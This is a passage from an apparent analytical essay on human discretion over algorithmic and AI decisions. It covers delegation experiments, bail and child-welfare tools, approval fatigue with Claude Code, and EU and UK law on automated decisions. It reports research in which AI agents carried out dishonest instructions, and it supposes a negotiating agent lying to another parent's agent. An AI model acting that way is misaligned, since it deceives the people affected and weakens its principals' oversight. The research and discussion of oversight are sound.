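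Firms did well when both delegated, each earning 120 points every round, but after the first game this happened in only about a quarter of the pairs. In about half, one player delegated and the other set prices by hand. Many of those pricing by hand charged 3 and took the whole market, matched the algorithm's punishment price of 1 in the next round, and undercut it again as soon as it returned to 4. This earned them 180 + 30 = 210 points every two rounds, less than the 240 they would have made by keeping their price at 4. The player who had delegated earned 0 + 30. Normann and colleagues conclude that the undercutters wanted to beat their opponent, even if they earned less themselves. The player who had delegated could not change tactics until the game ended, as someone pricing by hand could have, and had good reason not to delegate again.

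People who received recommendations also kept prices low by departing from them. When the algorithm recommended 4, they often charged less. When it recommended 1, the punishment price, between 32 and 43 per cent charged more, depending on the game. Some may have meant this as a peace offering, but it prolonged the punishment, because the algorithm keeps recommending 1 until both firms have charged it. In one market it did so for 21 rounds.

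When both firms used software recommendations that they could override, each earned about 69 points a round, compared with 120 when both delegated fully. Human interference benefited customers by saving them from paying the highest price. Whether delegation helps the group therefore depends on whether the group includes customers, and a designer who consults only the firms would count the overrides as errors.

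### Vague instructions and honesty

Delegation can also affect how honestly people treat each other. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, had people instruct machines to carry out tasks in which cheating paid. According to the preprint, *Experimental evidence that delegating to intelligent machines can increase dishonest behaviour*, people sought more cheating when they could set the machine a broad goal or train it on examples instead of telling it what to do. The effect appeared both when people chose to delegate and when they had to, so it can't have arisen only because dishonest people are keener to delegate.

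Köbis and colleagues also compared machines with human agents who received instructions in ordinary language. They report that the machines were far more likely to carry out fully dishonest instructions, although people did not always ask machines to cheat more than they asked other people to. Explicit, task-specific prohibitions reduced the machines' compliance but usually did not end it. A human agent can refuse to cheat, so replacing that person with software removes their discretion as well as their labour.

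Broad goals in standing instructions cover cases that nobody foresaw, but they also allow a person to benefit from conduct she would never request. A father might tell his agent to "get me Christmas", and the agent might falsely tell the mother's agent that he has already booked flights. The mother may then give up the week because of a lie he did not ask for. An app could reduce this risk by separating factual claims from preferences and asking him to confirm any claim before his agent uses it.

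Köbis and colleagues studied people and the agents they instructed, not negotiations among several parties. We can only guess how far the dishonesty they found would spread if every party had an agent and expected the others' agents to bluff.

### Deciding in advance

Some experiments have found that delegation makes people more cooperative. In a collective-risk dilemma, each member of a group chooses how much of her money to put towards a shared target, and if the group misses it, everyone is likely to lose what she kept. Domingos and colleagues, in a 2021 experiment that Zhu and colleagues cite, found more cooperation in this dilemma when people delegated to agents that played for them. De Melo, Marsella and Gratch reported a similar effect in 2019 for dilemmas involving autonomous vehicles, where people who programmed a vehicle beforehand chose the option that was better for everyone more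 often than people who decided as they drove. The researchers suggested that programming makes the immediate selfish reward less prominent.

These results are consistent with those from the robot cars because the software took over different tasks. Somebody who programs a vehicle to give way has already decided to give way, and the program carries out that decision even if the person later becomes impatient. The drivers with automatic steering had no such decision to make in advance, since their cars would avoid the crash whether or not the drivers cared about each other.

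Anthropic's *Project Deal* describes a trial of advance instructions outside a game, using real belongings. In December 2025, the company ran a one-week classified market for employees at its San Francisco office. Its model, Claude, interviewed them about what they would sell and what they might buy. According to NDTV, 69 people took part, and Claude also asked how each person's agent should negotiate. Anthropic turned the answers into the agents' instructions. The agents, with $100 each, then posted advertisements, haggled and closed 186 deals. Employees then brought in the goods, including a snowboard and a bag of ping-pong balls.

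Shopifreaks' *Anthropic ran a pilot called Project Deal where AI agents represented employees* (2026) reports that the company ran four versions of the market with different models. People represented by more advanced models got objectively better deals, and those who did worse didn't appear to notice. A seller who did worse may be free to change her instructions but never see a reason to. This discretion is of little use to her unless she can compare her results with other people's.

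The trial can't show whether delegation made the employees better off, because it compared models with each other, not with people trading for themselves. The employees were also colleagues trading cheap goods, at a company that sells the agents. Someone selling a car to a stranger might want to see the offer before her agent accepts it.

### Why the results differ

In the chip game, a player who used a delegate still needed another player to accept a trade, whereas a driver with automatic steering needed nothing from the other driver. This difference may explain why software could take over decisions in the chip game without ending cooperation, while automatic steering removed the drivers' reason to cooperate. Before adding automation, a designer can check whether each party will still need anything from the others.

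What people know about each other's software probably matters too. The chip traders couldn't tell which offers came from an agent. The pricing algorithm followed a simple rule that its human opponents had practised against. They could often tell when a rival had delegated fully, and some then took advantage of it. Zhu and colleagues warn that the benefits in their game might disappear if players knew when they were dealing with an AI. Hiding the AI is a poor solution outside a laboratory, because people may reasonably want to know whether they are negotiating with a person or an AI.

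The experiments also differed in how long a decision to delegate was binding. A chip trader could take back control on her next turn, whereas a firm that delegated had to wait for the game to end. Zhu and colleagues propose a veto window as a compromise but haven't tested it. Much of the benefit could disappear if users feel obliged to check every move.

No experiment varied these features one at a time, so they are plausible but unproven explanations. The participants were also mostly strangers playing for small sums, while separated parents or supermarket staff have a history together and expect to deal with each other again.

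The automatic brake may be the most useful model for such people. It stopped the cars and let the drivers settle who would go first, and they took turns most often when they could also send a message. When both parents ask for the same week, a parenting app could similarly hold the calendar for a day, show each parent the other's request, and let them write to each other before it suggests a split.

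## Field evidence on whether people still decide

The drivers and traders in those experiments used the software only briefly. Judges, call screeners, merchants and warehouse packers work with software every day, and their records help show how often people depart from what it proposes, whether the results are better when they do, and whether they can still judge a case without it.

The answer to one question can be good even when the answer to another is bad. The supermarket manager might rewrite a fifth of every rota and make it worse each time. The manager at the other branch might make very few changes, all of them improvements, but gradually forget how to draft a rota.

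### How often people depart from the software

Bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city decide whether defendants wait for trial at home or in jail. An algorithm scores each defendant from 1 to 6 for the risk of missing a court date and, separately, for the risk of a new arrest. It then recommends release or detention, and the judges may override it for any reason. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2025) measured what the judges' discretion adds in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*. Their 2023 working paper covers 37,855 cases and 62 judges from October 2016 to March 2020.

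The judges overrode 18 per cent of the recommendations. They released 54 per cent of the defendants whom the algorithm recommended detaining, and detained 12 per cent of those it recommended releasing. Because it recommended release in about 84 per cent of cases, slightly more than half of the overrides were harsher than the recommendation. But the judges did take the algorithm into account. At the score where the recommendation switches from release to detention, the release rate drops by nearly 14 percentage points. Defendants just either side of that score pose similar risks, so the recommendation itself probably accounts for most of the drop.

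Staff at the child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, can also overrule their software. When a teacher or relative reports a family, a call screener recommends whether to investigate and a supervisor decides. Since August 2016 they have seen a score from 1 to 20, which the Allegheny Family Screening Tool calculates from county records. If a child's predicted risk of entering foster care reaches 18, the screen labels the investigation "mandatory", although a supervisor can still refuse it. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that staff investigated only 66 per cent of the reports with this label.

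The tool changed which families staff investigated. Before it was introduced, they investigated 58 per cent of the reports that would have earned the label. Afterwards, they investigated 71 per cent of the reports that should have had it, though a fault in the tool sometimes made the screen show the wrong label. Staff investigated about 45 per cent of all reports both before and after, probably because the county investigates as many as it has the resources for.

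Departures are rarer in warehouses. At Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer, an algorithm tells packers which box to use and how to fill it. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting Human Discretion to Adjust Algorithmic Prescription*, found that packers departed from these instructions for 5.8 per cent of packages.

Override rates are not a reliable way to rank these people's discretion, because some have more reason than others to override. A packer seldom has a reason to want a different box. A judge who objects to jailing people whom no court has convicted may override the algorithm often because she would release more people in general, even if she agrees with it about who is riskiest.

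### Whether the departures improve results

A judge who releases more people than the algorithm recommends will usually see more of them miss court, however well she judges risk. Angelova and colleagues therefore compare each judge with the algorithm at her own release rate. The effect of her discretion is

Δ = M(judge) − M(algorithm)

where M is the share of released defendants who miss court or face a new arrest, and the algorithm releases the same share of defendants as she does, starting with the lowest scores.

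Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants and 16 of those released miss court or are arrested again, a misconduct rate of 20 per cent. If releasing the 80 defendants with the lowest algorithmic scores would have led to 14 such cases, the algorithm's rate would be 17.5 per cent, and the judge's discretion would have added 2.5 percentage points.

She jailed some of those 80 defendants, so nobody knows what they would have done if released. But judges work rotating shifts, so cases are assigned largely by chance, and other judges will have released similar defendants. The researchers take all defendants below a given score and compare misconduct across judges who released different shares of them. They then extend the trend to estimate misconduct if a judge released them all. Without the largely random assignment of cases, the data would be compatible with any share of judges from zero to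 98 per cent doing worse than the algorithm.

On average, the judges' discretion raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15 per cent. Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10 per cent did better. Nearly 70 per cent of the judges would have done better by choosing their overrides at random.

The stronger and weaker judges overrode the algorithm at similar rates and for defendants with similar scores and records. They seem to have differed in how they used information that the algorithm lacked. In a survey, the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race, while the stronger ones gave more to mental health, drug use and financial resources. The weaker judges also reacted to irrelevant events. According to the National Bureau of Economic Research summary *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024), their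 release rate fell by up to about 12 percentage points after they heard the case of an unrelated defendant arrested for a serious violent crime while awaiting trial, while the stronger judges' rate barely moved.

This is strong causal evidence, but it depends on a narrow definition of success. Bail judges in this city are legally required to consider only the risk of misconduct before trial, so if some judges cared about other things, the study would count the effect on their decisions as error. The estimates for individual judges are also too imprecise to identify the best judges reliably, so the court couldn't simply reserve overrides for them.

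Overrides have also done harm in business. Angelova and colleagues cite earlier research in which hiring managers who more often overrode recommendations ended up with worse hires. Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020), in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power*, tested overrides at a car-parts retailer where merchants could change software's stocking decisions. The overrides reduced profitability by 5.77 per cent overall, lowering it for mature and declining products but raising it for products whose sales were still growing. One plausible reason is that newer products have little sales history for software to learn from, so a merchant's knowledge of the market is more useful.

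The warehouse packers' departures from the algorithm's instructions increased packing time. Sun and colleagues attribute these departures to two causes. Sometimes a packer had information the algorithm lacked and found a better solution. At other times the instructions were too fiddly to follow exactly, so the packer took a larger box. The researchers built a new algorithm that predicted which packages would cause this second problem and changed their instructions in advance. They then randomly assigned orders to the old or new version. For the targeted packages, packers switched to a larger box 23.8 per cent of the time under the new version, compared with 29.5 per cent under the old one, and average packing time fell by 4.5 per cent.

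This experiment shows the benefit of software that anticipates packers' overrides, but it doesn't test what would happen if packers had to follow the software. The fall in the override rate was good news here because packers had less to correct.

### When staff caught the software's mistakes

The best evidence in favour of overrides comes from the fault in Allegheny County. Database queries wrongly returned zeros for some parts of a family's history, so staff sometimes saw a score that was too low or too high. The county later recalculated the scores, which let De-Arteaga and colleagues compare the scores staff saw with the correct ones. Their main data covered 11,802 reports.

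Reports showing the same score did not all have the same chance of an investigation, so staff were not following the screen blindly. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, staff investigated almost 60 per cent of those whose true score was higher, but only about 30 per cent of the others. When investigators visited the families, they opened a case for more than half of the first group and 15 per cent of the second, so staff had evidently noticed real differences between the reports.

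They were less good at spotting scores that were too high. They still investigated 57 per cent of the reports that the screen wrongly labelled mandatory, compared with 66 per cent of all reports with that label. Below the highest scores, overestimates made little difference to their decisions.

De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that staff did this well because they could still hear the caller and open the county's records, which had the correct history, and because they had learned to screen calls before the tool existed. The study can't show which of these mattered, because nobody assigned the errors at random or varied the working conditions. Most errors were also small. The "true" score is only what the tool would have displayed if it had worked properly, so staff could agree with it and still be wrong about the child.

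Staff may also have made fairer choices than the tool would have made alone. Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022) compared staff decisions with a hypothetical policy of investigating every family with a high score in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*. They reported that staff had cut the gap between Black and white children from 20 to 9 percentage points. The county then supplied corrected data, and Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) reran the calculations in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*. The table uses the corrected figures, and its second row comes from their counts of mandatory cases.

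| Share of reported children investigated | Black children | White children | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool alone, investigating every high score (hypothetical) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |
| Tool alone, investigating only "mandatory" cases (hypothetical) | 32.5% | 20.8% | 11.7 |
| Staff before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
| Staff with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |

The staff's gap is smaller than under either hypothetical policy, but it hardly changed when the tool was introduced. "Reduce" therefore somewhat overstates what happened, because staff kept roughly the gap they already had instead of adopting the tool's larger one.

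The same correction reversed a finding about accuracy. In the original data, the tool alone was right for 51.0 per cent of children and staff using it for 46.5 per cent; in the new data, the figures were 48.4 and 50.4 per cent. Stapleton and colleagues no longer think the data show which is more accurate. They also doubt that the comparison is fair to the staff. The tool predicts whether, within two years, someone will report the child again or the child will enter foster care. The staff were not trying to predict either. One worker dismissed a parent's prison sentence from ten years earlier because it "has nothing to do with what's going on today", according to GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), an account of the research for general readers.

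Software can also correct people's judgments. In *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment in child protection, giving workers access to an algorithm's score reduced the racial gap in investigations of children with low scores. The researchers suggest that a low score may have prompted workers to compare a Black child with other low-risk children instead of relying on a stereotype.

### Can records prove expertise?

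Georgia State University randomly assigned 1,037 students who entered in 2016 either to its ordinary advisers or to a small, specially trained team. The team reviewed degree plans, met students regularly and could see risk predictions from software. After six years, the team's students had a graduation rate 7 per cent higher than those with ordinary advisers. Ten other institutions ran the same trial, and none found significant benefits.

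The university assigned students to the whole package, so the trial can't show how much of the benefit came from the advisers' own judgement. Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues (2025), in *Discretion in the Loop*, looked for signs of that judgement in the team's logs, which covered 5,269 meetings and 20 kinds of advice. They paired students with nearly identical enrolment records and, in the data, randomly swapped the advice the two had received. If the advice had depended only on those records and had not affected the students, swapping it should not have weakened its link to their later results.

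For five kinds of advice, such as developing a degree plan or correcting a schedule, the link between advice and results was stronger in the real data than in the shuffled versions. These five made up 67 per cent of all the advice given. Schechtman and colleagues call this share only "potentially" expert, and they prove that records of this kind can never establish whether it was. For example, a student who already intends to return next term is more likely to ask for a schedule, so recommending one will predict her return even if it has no effect. Three of the five kinds of advice were associated with worse results, perhaps because advisers had spotted students in trouble or because the advice was bad.

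The test also favours the advisers because it compares them with software that uses only the data the university had at enrolment. A system with access to last week's grades might account for some of what looks like human insight. Still, the advisers' notes offer some evidence of such insight. One adviser arranged a schedule with classrooms close together for a student whose medical condition made walking difficult, which no risk score would have suggested. The researchers had no record of the scores that advisers saw, so the study can't show how often advisers departed from the software.

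### People and software combined

*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pools 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. The shortfall was 0.23 standard deviations, which is small but unlikely to be due to chance.

For design, how the results varied matters more than the average. When people were better than the AI at a task, the combination tended to beat both. When the AI was better, adding a person tended to make the results worse. Combining the two also worsened results on tasks that involved making a decision, while combinations did significantly better on tasks that involved creating something, such as text or images. The search for studies ended in June 2023, so nearly all the systems predate today's models. The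 experiments also had a score for ranking people, AI and the two together, whereas two parents dividing the holidays have no such score.

Taken with the evidence on judges and merchants, this is a serious objection to treating frequent overrides as a sign of healthy discretion, because people can decide freely and still decide badly. A company that set its managers a target for overrides would get more of them, but the bail judges' record gives little reason to expect better rotas. However, the objection concerns whether people should decide rather than whether they still do, since even the judges who did worse than a coin toss were making their own decisions.

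### One decision-maker or several parties

The field studies differ in how closely they resemble coordination.

| Decision | Who decides | Who else has a stake | How far it involves coordination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bail | One judge | The defendant and possible victims | Hardly at all. The judge usually decides before the defendant appears by video |
| Investigating a report | A call screener, then a supervisor | The child, the family, and other families who need an investigator | Partly. Two officials act in turn and share scarce investigators, but families have no say |
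| College advice | An adviser recommends and the student chooses | Families and teachers | Partly. Two people must agree on a plan, with mostly shared aims |
| Stocking car parts | A merchant | Shops and customers | Little. The study measured the retailer's profit |
| Packing boxes | A packer | Customers and other warehouse staff | Partly. The work has to fit together, but interests rarely conflict |

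None of these studies includes two parties with conflicting interests who can each refuse the software's proposal. They are therefore weak evidence of how Ana and Ben would respond to each other's changes, though they are good evidence of how a supermarket manager might treat a proposed rota. They also measure an override by its result for one case or one company. When a supervisor investigates a family against the tool's recommendation, an investigator has less time for another family, and the studies don't track what happens to that family.

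### How displacement happens

Workload is the most obvious cause. For *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (2022), Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues spent about 37.5 hours observing and interviewing hotline staff in Allegheny County. They watched two supervisors make 14 decisions in a total of an hour and a half, about six and a half minutes each. The county's records contain hundreds of items that might be relevant to a case, far more than anyone could read in that time, so a single score is bound to be attractive even to someone who distrusts it.

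Deadlines have a similar effect. Schechtman and colleagues cite research in which people relied more on algorithms when they had to decide quickly. In the bail study, hearings generally lasted less than five minutes, and judges usually decided beforehand from a written report. But none of these field studies varied the workload or the time allowed. The St. Louis homelessness records, where departures varied with the number of open places, can't isolate the effect of workload either. The evidence that haste causes displacement still comes mainly from laboratory experiments.

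Field evidence is better on what people risk by disagreeing with an AI tool. In Allegheny County, a supervisor must go through an override process to refuse a "mandatory" investigation, but not to accept one. Kawakami and colleagues found that organisational pressure and incentives affected how much staff relied on the tool. This may partly explain why investigations of the highest-scoring families rose, but staff may also have found the high scores convincing.

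Albright separates these two explanations in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*. Bail judges received an explicit recommendation in some cases but not in others. In borderline cases, a lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 per cent. McKay (2025) explains in *Who decides?* that this happened even when the predicted risk stayed the same, so the judges hadn't learned anything new about the defendant. Albright interprets this as evidence that a recommendation makes mistakes less damaging for the judge. If she releases someone who then commits a crime, she can point out that the algorithm recommended it.

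Fear of blame can also push judges to follow recommendations. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Their behaviour returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct hardly changed. Electoral pressure seems to have made the judges more compliant without making them more accurate. In the simulated flight task, by contrast, people who were accountable for their accuracy made fewer automation-bias errors. A manager who must explain her overrides to head office, but never her agreements, may respond as the judges did.

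#### Repeated approval

Approval fatigue is the tendency to stop reading requests when they keep coming. Some of the largest samples come from Claude Code, an Anthropic program that writes and runs software and by default asks permission for many of its actions. In *Claude Code auto mode* (2026), Anthropic reported that users approved 93 per cent of these requests. Like the two supermarket managers' signatures, this figure doesn't show who had read what they approved.

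Anthropic's *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice* (2026) reports that new users let the agent approve all its own actions in about 20 per cent of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40 per cent. Yet experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent for new users. Anthropic attributes this to people moving from approving each step to watching for when they need to step in. On the most complex tasks, the agent paused to ask for clarification more than twice as often as people interrupted it.

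This looks better than plain fatigue, but it is a company's account of its own product. Experienced users may differ from those who gave up, and an interruption doesn't prove that anyone caught a mistake. The data also cover cases where one person supervises one program, usually on her own work. Reviewers may have less to go on than an approval rate implies. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, points out that a reviewer can appear ineffective because the interface hides the evidence she needs.

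#### Loss of practice

Software can now highlight suspicious areas on the screen while doctors search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined four Polish centres that began using such software for some procedures but not others. In the three months before the centres introduced the software, experienced doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients. In the three months after, the rate fell to 22.4 per cent among the 648 patients they examined without it.

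A fall of six percentage points among experienced doctors is worrying, and the researchers adjusted for differences such as patients' age and sex. But they didn't randomly assign patients to be examined with or without the software, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. The centres also carried out many more colonoscopies in the second period, counting those with the software, and busier doctors may have missed more. A comparison of two short periods also can't show whether the doctors had lost a skill or had just become less vigilant when the highlights weren't there. A refresher course might help with a lost skill, but would do less to change a habit of waiting to be prompted.

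The hotline staff who caught the tool's errors had practised without a score and still read the records themselves, which are the advantages this study suggests people may lose. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether staff who joined after 2016 would do as well, but can't tell from their data. The same doubt applies to any supermarket manager who has never drafted a rota by hand. None of these studies followed people long enough to observe what happens when staff without that earlier experience take over.

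### Policies that rely on human oversight

Many governments respond to worries about algorithms by requiring a person to oversee them. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Ben Green, 2022) reviews 41 such policies. Some restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine, some require that officials keep the discretion to overrule the machine, and some require human involvement to be "meaningful".

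Green found two flaws in these policies. First, the evidence suggests that people mostly can't do what the policies ask, since they struggle to judge the quality of an algorithm's advice and often fail to correct its errors. Second, the policies do harm by making a faulty algorithm look safe. An agency can buy a poor system, assign an official to oversee it and blame her when it goes wrong, which is another example of the moral crumple zone.

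The bail study published since then supports the first criticism, because most of the judges made the results worse. Allegheny County is at least a partial exception. Its staff corrected some of the tool's errors, but they had independent access to the facts, which a policy that only requires "a human in the loop" wouldn't guarantee.

Green would reverse the burden of proof. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and produce evidence that people can oversee it as the agency proposes. The public could then review and reject the plan. This demand is sensible but hard to meet in advance. The best evidence that Allegheny County's staff could catch the tool's mistakes exists only because the tool went wrong while the county was using it on real families.

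## Legal tests of whether a person made the decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, is probably the best-known rule against leaving decisions entirely to machines. It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A company can avoid the rule by showing that a person made the decision, so courts have had to work out what the company must show.

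Article 22 protects the people a decision affects, not the discretion of whoever was supposed to make it. If the supermarket manager signs her rotas without reading them, Article 22 gives her no protection, but it might help Ana if the program cut Ana's hours enough to hurt her income. It doesn't help a company dropped as a supplier by its biggest customer's software, because the GDPR protects only natural persons.

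### When a score is the decision

The leading judgment is *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), from the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU). A lender had refused a loan to the applicant, OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. She asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held on her and to erase some that she said was wrong. SCHUFA told her her score and roughly how it calculates scores, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also said that its clients made the actual decisions about contracts.

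Article 22 applies when there is a decision, it rests solely on automated processing, and its effects are legal or similarly significant. The CJEU found that SCHUFA's scoring met all three conditions. It read "decision" broadly enough to include calculating the probability that someone will repay a loan, and nobody disputed that the calculation was automated profiling. The effect was significant because banks drew "strongly" on the score. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score almost always led to refusal. SCHUFA therefore made a decision under Article 22 when it produced the score, although a bank still had the formal authority to lend.

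The CJEU wanted to make sure OQ could get an explanation of the score. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to give one, and the bank generally couldn't because it didn't have the information.

The judgment sets no percentage for "strongly", and the CJEU took the German court's finding about refusals as given. That finding has the same weakness as an override rate, since a bank whose staff read every file might also refuse almost everyone with a low score. To show that its staff decide for themselves, such a bank would need evidence that they sometimes depart from the score when the facts call for it, or that changing the score alone doesn't change their decisions.

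The judgment could affect suppliers of coordination software. Suppose Rosa's hospital buys a readmission score from an outside company, and clinicians keep nearly every patient who scores above 80 in the hospital. The company might then count as making the decision under Article 22, even though a clinician signs every discharge order.

A decision can be lawful even if software alone made it. Article 22 allows solely automated decisions that are necessary for a contract, that the law authorises with suitable safeguards, or to which the affected person has explicitly consented. In each case, they must at least be able to obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. People can therefore take part before the decision, which may take it outside Article 22, or afterwards, as a safeguard. A parenting app that divided the holidays with both parents' explicit consent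 might need human involvement only afterwards. But an employee who reconsidered the split would probably know much less about the family than either parent.

### Uber's reviewers in Kraków

Uber closed four drivers' accounts after accusing them of fraud. It told the Dutch courts that software had used dozens of rules to look for suspicious activity, and that two members of its risk team had then made the final decision. According to *Uber judgment*, by the law firm BDK Advokati, Uber's protocols required these employees to analyse other facts as well as the software's information. Both had to agree before Uber closed an account. The law firm De Clercq reports that the Amsterdam District Court accepted this as meaningful human intervention in 2021.

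On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed in the case of three of the drivers. Uber said its team in Kraków had investigated each case by hand, but the company had not shown that the investigation was much more than a "purely symbolic act", according to WageIndicator's summary of the judgment, *April 2023*. The court had no examples or figures for cases in which staff spoke to a driver after a temporary block and then decided whether to close the account. BDK Advokati also report that Uber had not explained how its staff influenced the decisions, and that the court saw no evidence that the company had contacted these three drivers or let them give their side.

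The fourth driver lost on this point because Uber had interviewed him in person before closing his account. The court thought this made it plausible enough that a person had really intervened.

On paper, either of the two employees could stop Uber from closing an account. The District Court relied on that power, but the Court of Appeal wanted evidence of how they had used it. Its ruling doesn't establish that they never read the files. Uber might have won with a log showing how many drivers the team had cleared after the software flagged them, and why.

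An interview is useful evidence because it can bring out facts the software lacks, such as a road closure that explains a detour. But it is weak evidence of influence on the decision, because a company could interview every driver and then do whatever the software recommended.

*Leg het me nog één keer uit* (Metikoš, 2023), an annotation of the rulings, cites EU regulators' guidelines on the same question. The guidelines require human involvement to be more than symbolic, and the person must have the authority and competence to change the decision. The Kraków team may have had both, but Uber lost because it did not show that the team had used them.

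### Matching, fares and the right to an explanation

On the same day, the Court of Appeal ruled in two related cases in which drivers wanted to know how Uber matched them with passengers and set fares, and how its rival Ola calculated fraud scores and allocated journeys. These cases are closer to coordination than the account closures, because every match gives one driver a fare that another might have had. Uber could hardly have argued that a person approved each match. The District Court had decided that Uber's matching didn't affect drivers significantly, but the Court of Appeal treated matching, pricing and fraud scoring as automated decisions covered by Article 22.

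As a result, Metikoš reports, the companies had to disclose which factors the software considered and how heavily it weighted them, at an aggregate level, in enough detail for drivers to understand the reasons for a decision. Uber and Ola objected that this would expose trade secrets and help fraudsters. The court replied that they could release part of the information and had no good reason to withhold all of it. Fountain Court, a London barristers' chambers with a member who advised the drivers' lawyer, says the court found complete secrecy disproportionate to the harm that unexplained dismissals did to drivers. Eurofound records that a court imposed a €584,000 penalty on Uber in October 2023 for failing to comply.

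Metikoš welcomes the explanations but objects to the Dutch court's ruling that this right to an explanation covers only decisions made solely by automated means. Austria's data protection authority had granted a request in 2020 where a person was involved. Under the Dutch reading, a company that adds a real human reviewer may no longer have to explain the algorithm under this provision, so a driver might get a better decision but a worse explanation of it. Eight months later, the SCHUFA judgment reduced this problem for scores that others follow closely, because such a score counts as an automated decision in its own right.

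### The fine of 2026

In August 2026 the Dutch Data Protection Authority fined Uber €824,990,000 over automatic account closures between 2018 and 2022. The case began with a complaint on behalf of 171 French drivers, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. The regulator found that Uber's software had closed accounts temporarily for suspected fraud, and temporarily or permanently for low customer ratings. It also found that Uber told drivers too little about these decisions.

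This case raises a simpler question than the 2023 rulings did. The regulator based its finding on a "complete absence of human intervention", as CNIL, the French regulator that cooperated on the case, put it in its notice *Automated decisions* (2026). The case therefore adds little about how much review is enough.

Uber disputes part of this account. Formosa Deportiva's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966m for automating driver suspensions* reports that the company says it never automated permanent account closures and argues that the fine is disproportionate because only 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021. Uber also said it dropped the policies years ago and now uses human reviews, according to Associated Press' *Uber fined nearly $1 billion by Dutch regulators over automated suspensions* (2026). Uber has appealed, and no court has yet made a final decision.

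### A person must close the account

The EU's Platform Work Directive of 2024 goes further than Article 22 of the GDPR for people who find work through apps, whether they are employees or self-employed. Article 10 of the directive requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or end a worker's account or contract, or any other decision that does equivalent harm. The rule has no exception for consent or contractual necessity, so a platform can't avoid it by adding a clause to its terms of service.

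Platforms must also have enough staff to oversee their automated systems. The staff need the competence, training and authority to do the job, including the power to override automated decisions, and the directive protects them from dismissal or discipline for using that power. This protection is a sensible response to the evidence that fear of blame makes people follow recommendations. At least every two years, platforms must evaluate how automated decisions affect workers, with workers' representatives involved. If they find a high risk of discrimination or an infringement of workers' rights, they must change the system or stop using it if necessary.

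Under Article 11, a worker can ask for an explanation of a decision and discuss the facts with a contact person who has the authority and training to deal with them. When a platform suspends an account or refuses payment, it has to give written reasons by the day the decision takes effect. If the worker requests a review, the platform has two weeks to reply. It must correct a decision that infringed the worker's rights, or offer compensation if it can't.

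The directive doesn't define what it means for a person to "take" a decision, so the argument over the Kraków team could arise again under the new rule. If an employee closes two hundred accounts in an afternoon by clicking a button for each, she has in one sense taken every decision, but a court that followed the Amsterdam approach would ask what she looked at and how often she refused to close an account.

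Member states have until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. Until a state does so, a driver there generally can't enforce it directly against a private company. A platform that operates in several countries therefore has to check each country's law, which may give workers more protection than the directive requires.

### Designing a system that people can oversee

The EU's AI Act regulates the system as well as the decision. Under Article 14, the provider of a high-risk AI system must design it so that people can effectively oversee it during use. Where appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority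 and support.

High-risk systems include software that allocates tasks based on workers' behaviour or personal traits. A rota program that ranks cashiers by how fast they scan would probably qualify, while one that uses only their availability might not.

These duties were due to take effect in August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, has postponed them. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses the Act lists, including employment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already covers.

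Article 14 mostly requires that overseers be *able* to act. For most systems, it doesn't require anyone to check each output. The main exception is remote biometric identification, where two qualified people generally have to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. A hospital could comply by providing a well-designed screen, a clear manual and a working stop button, even if its clinicians signed every discharge order unread. It could still fail the Amsterdam test, since it might have no evidence that a clinician influenced any particular decision.

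### "Meaningful human involvement" in the UK

The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR and added a statutory test for token human involvement. A decision is based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling. Ministers can make regulations about what does or doesn't count as meaningful.

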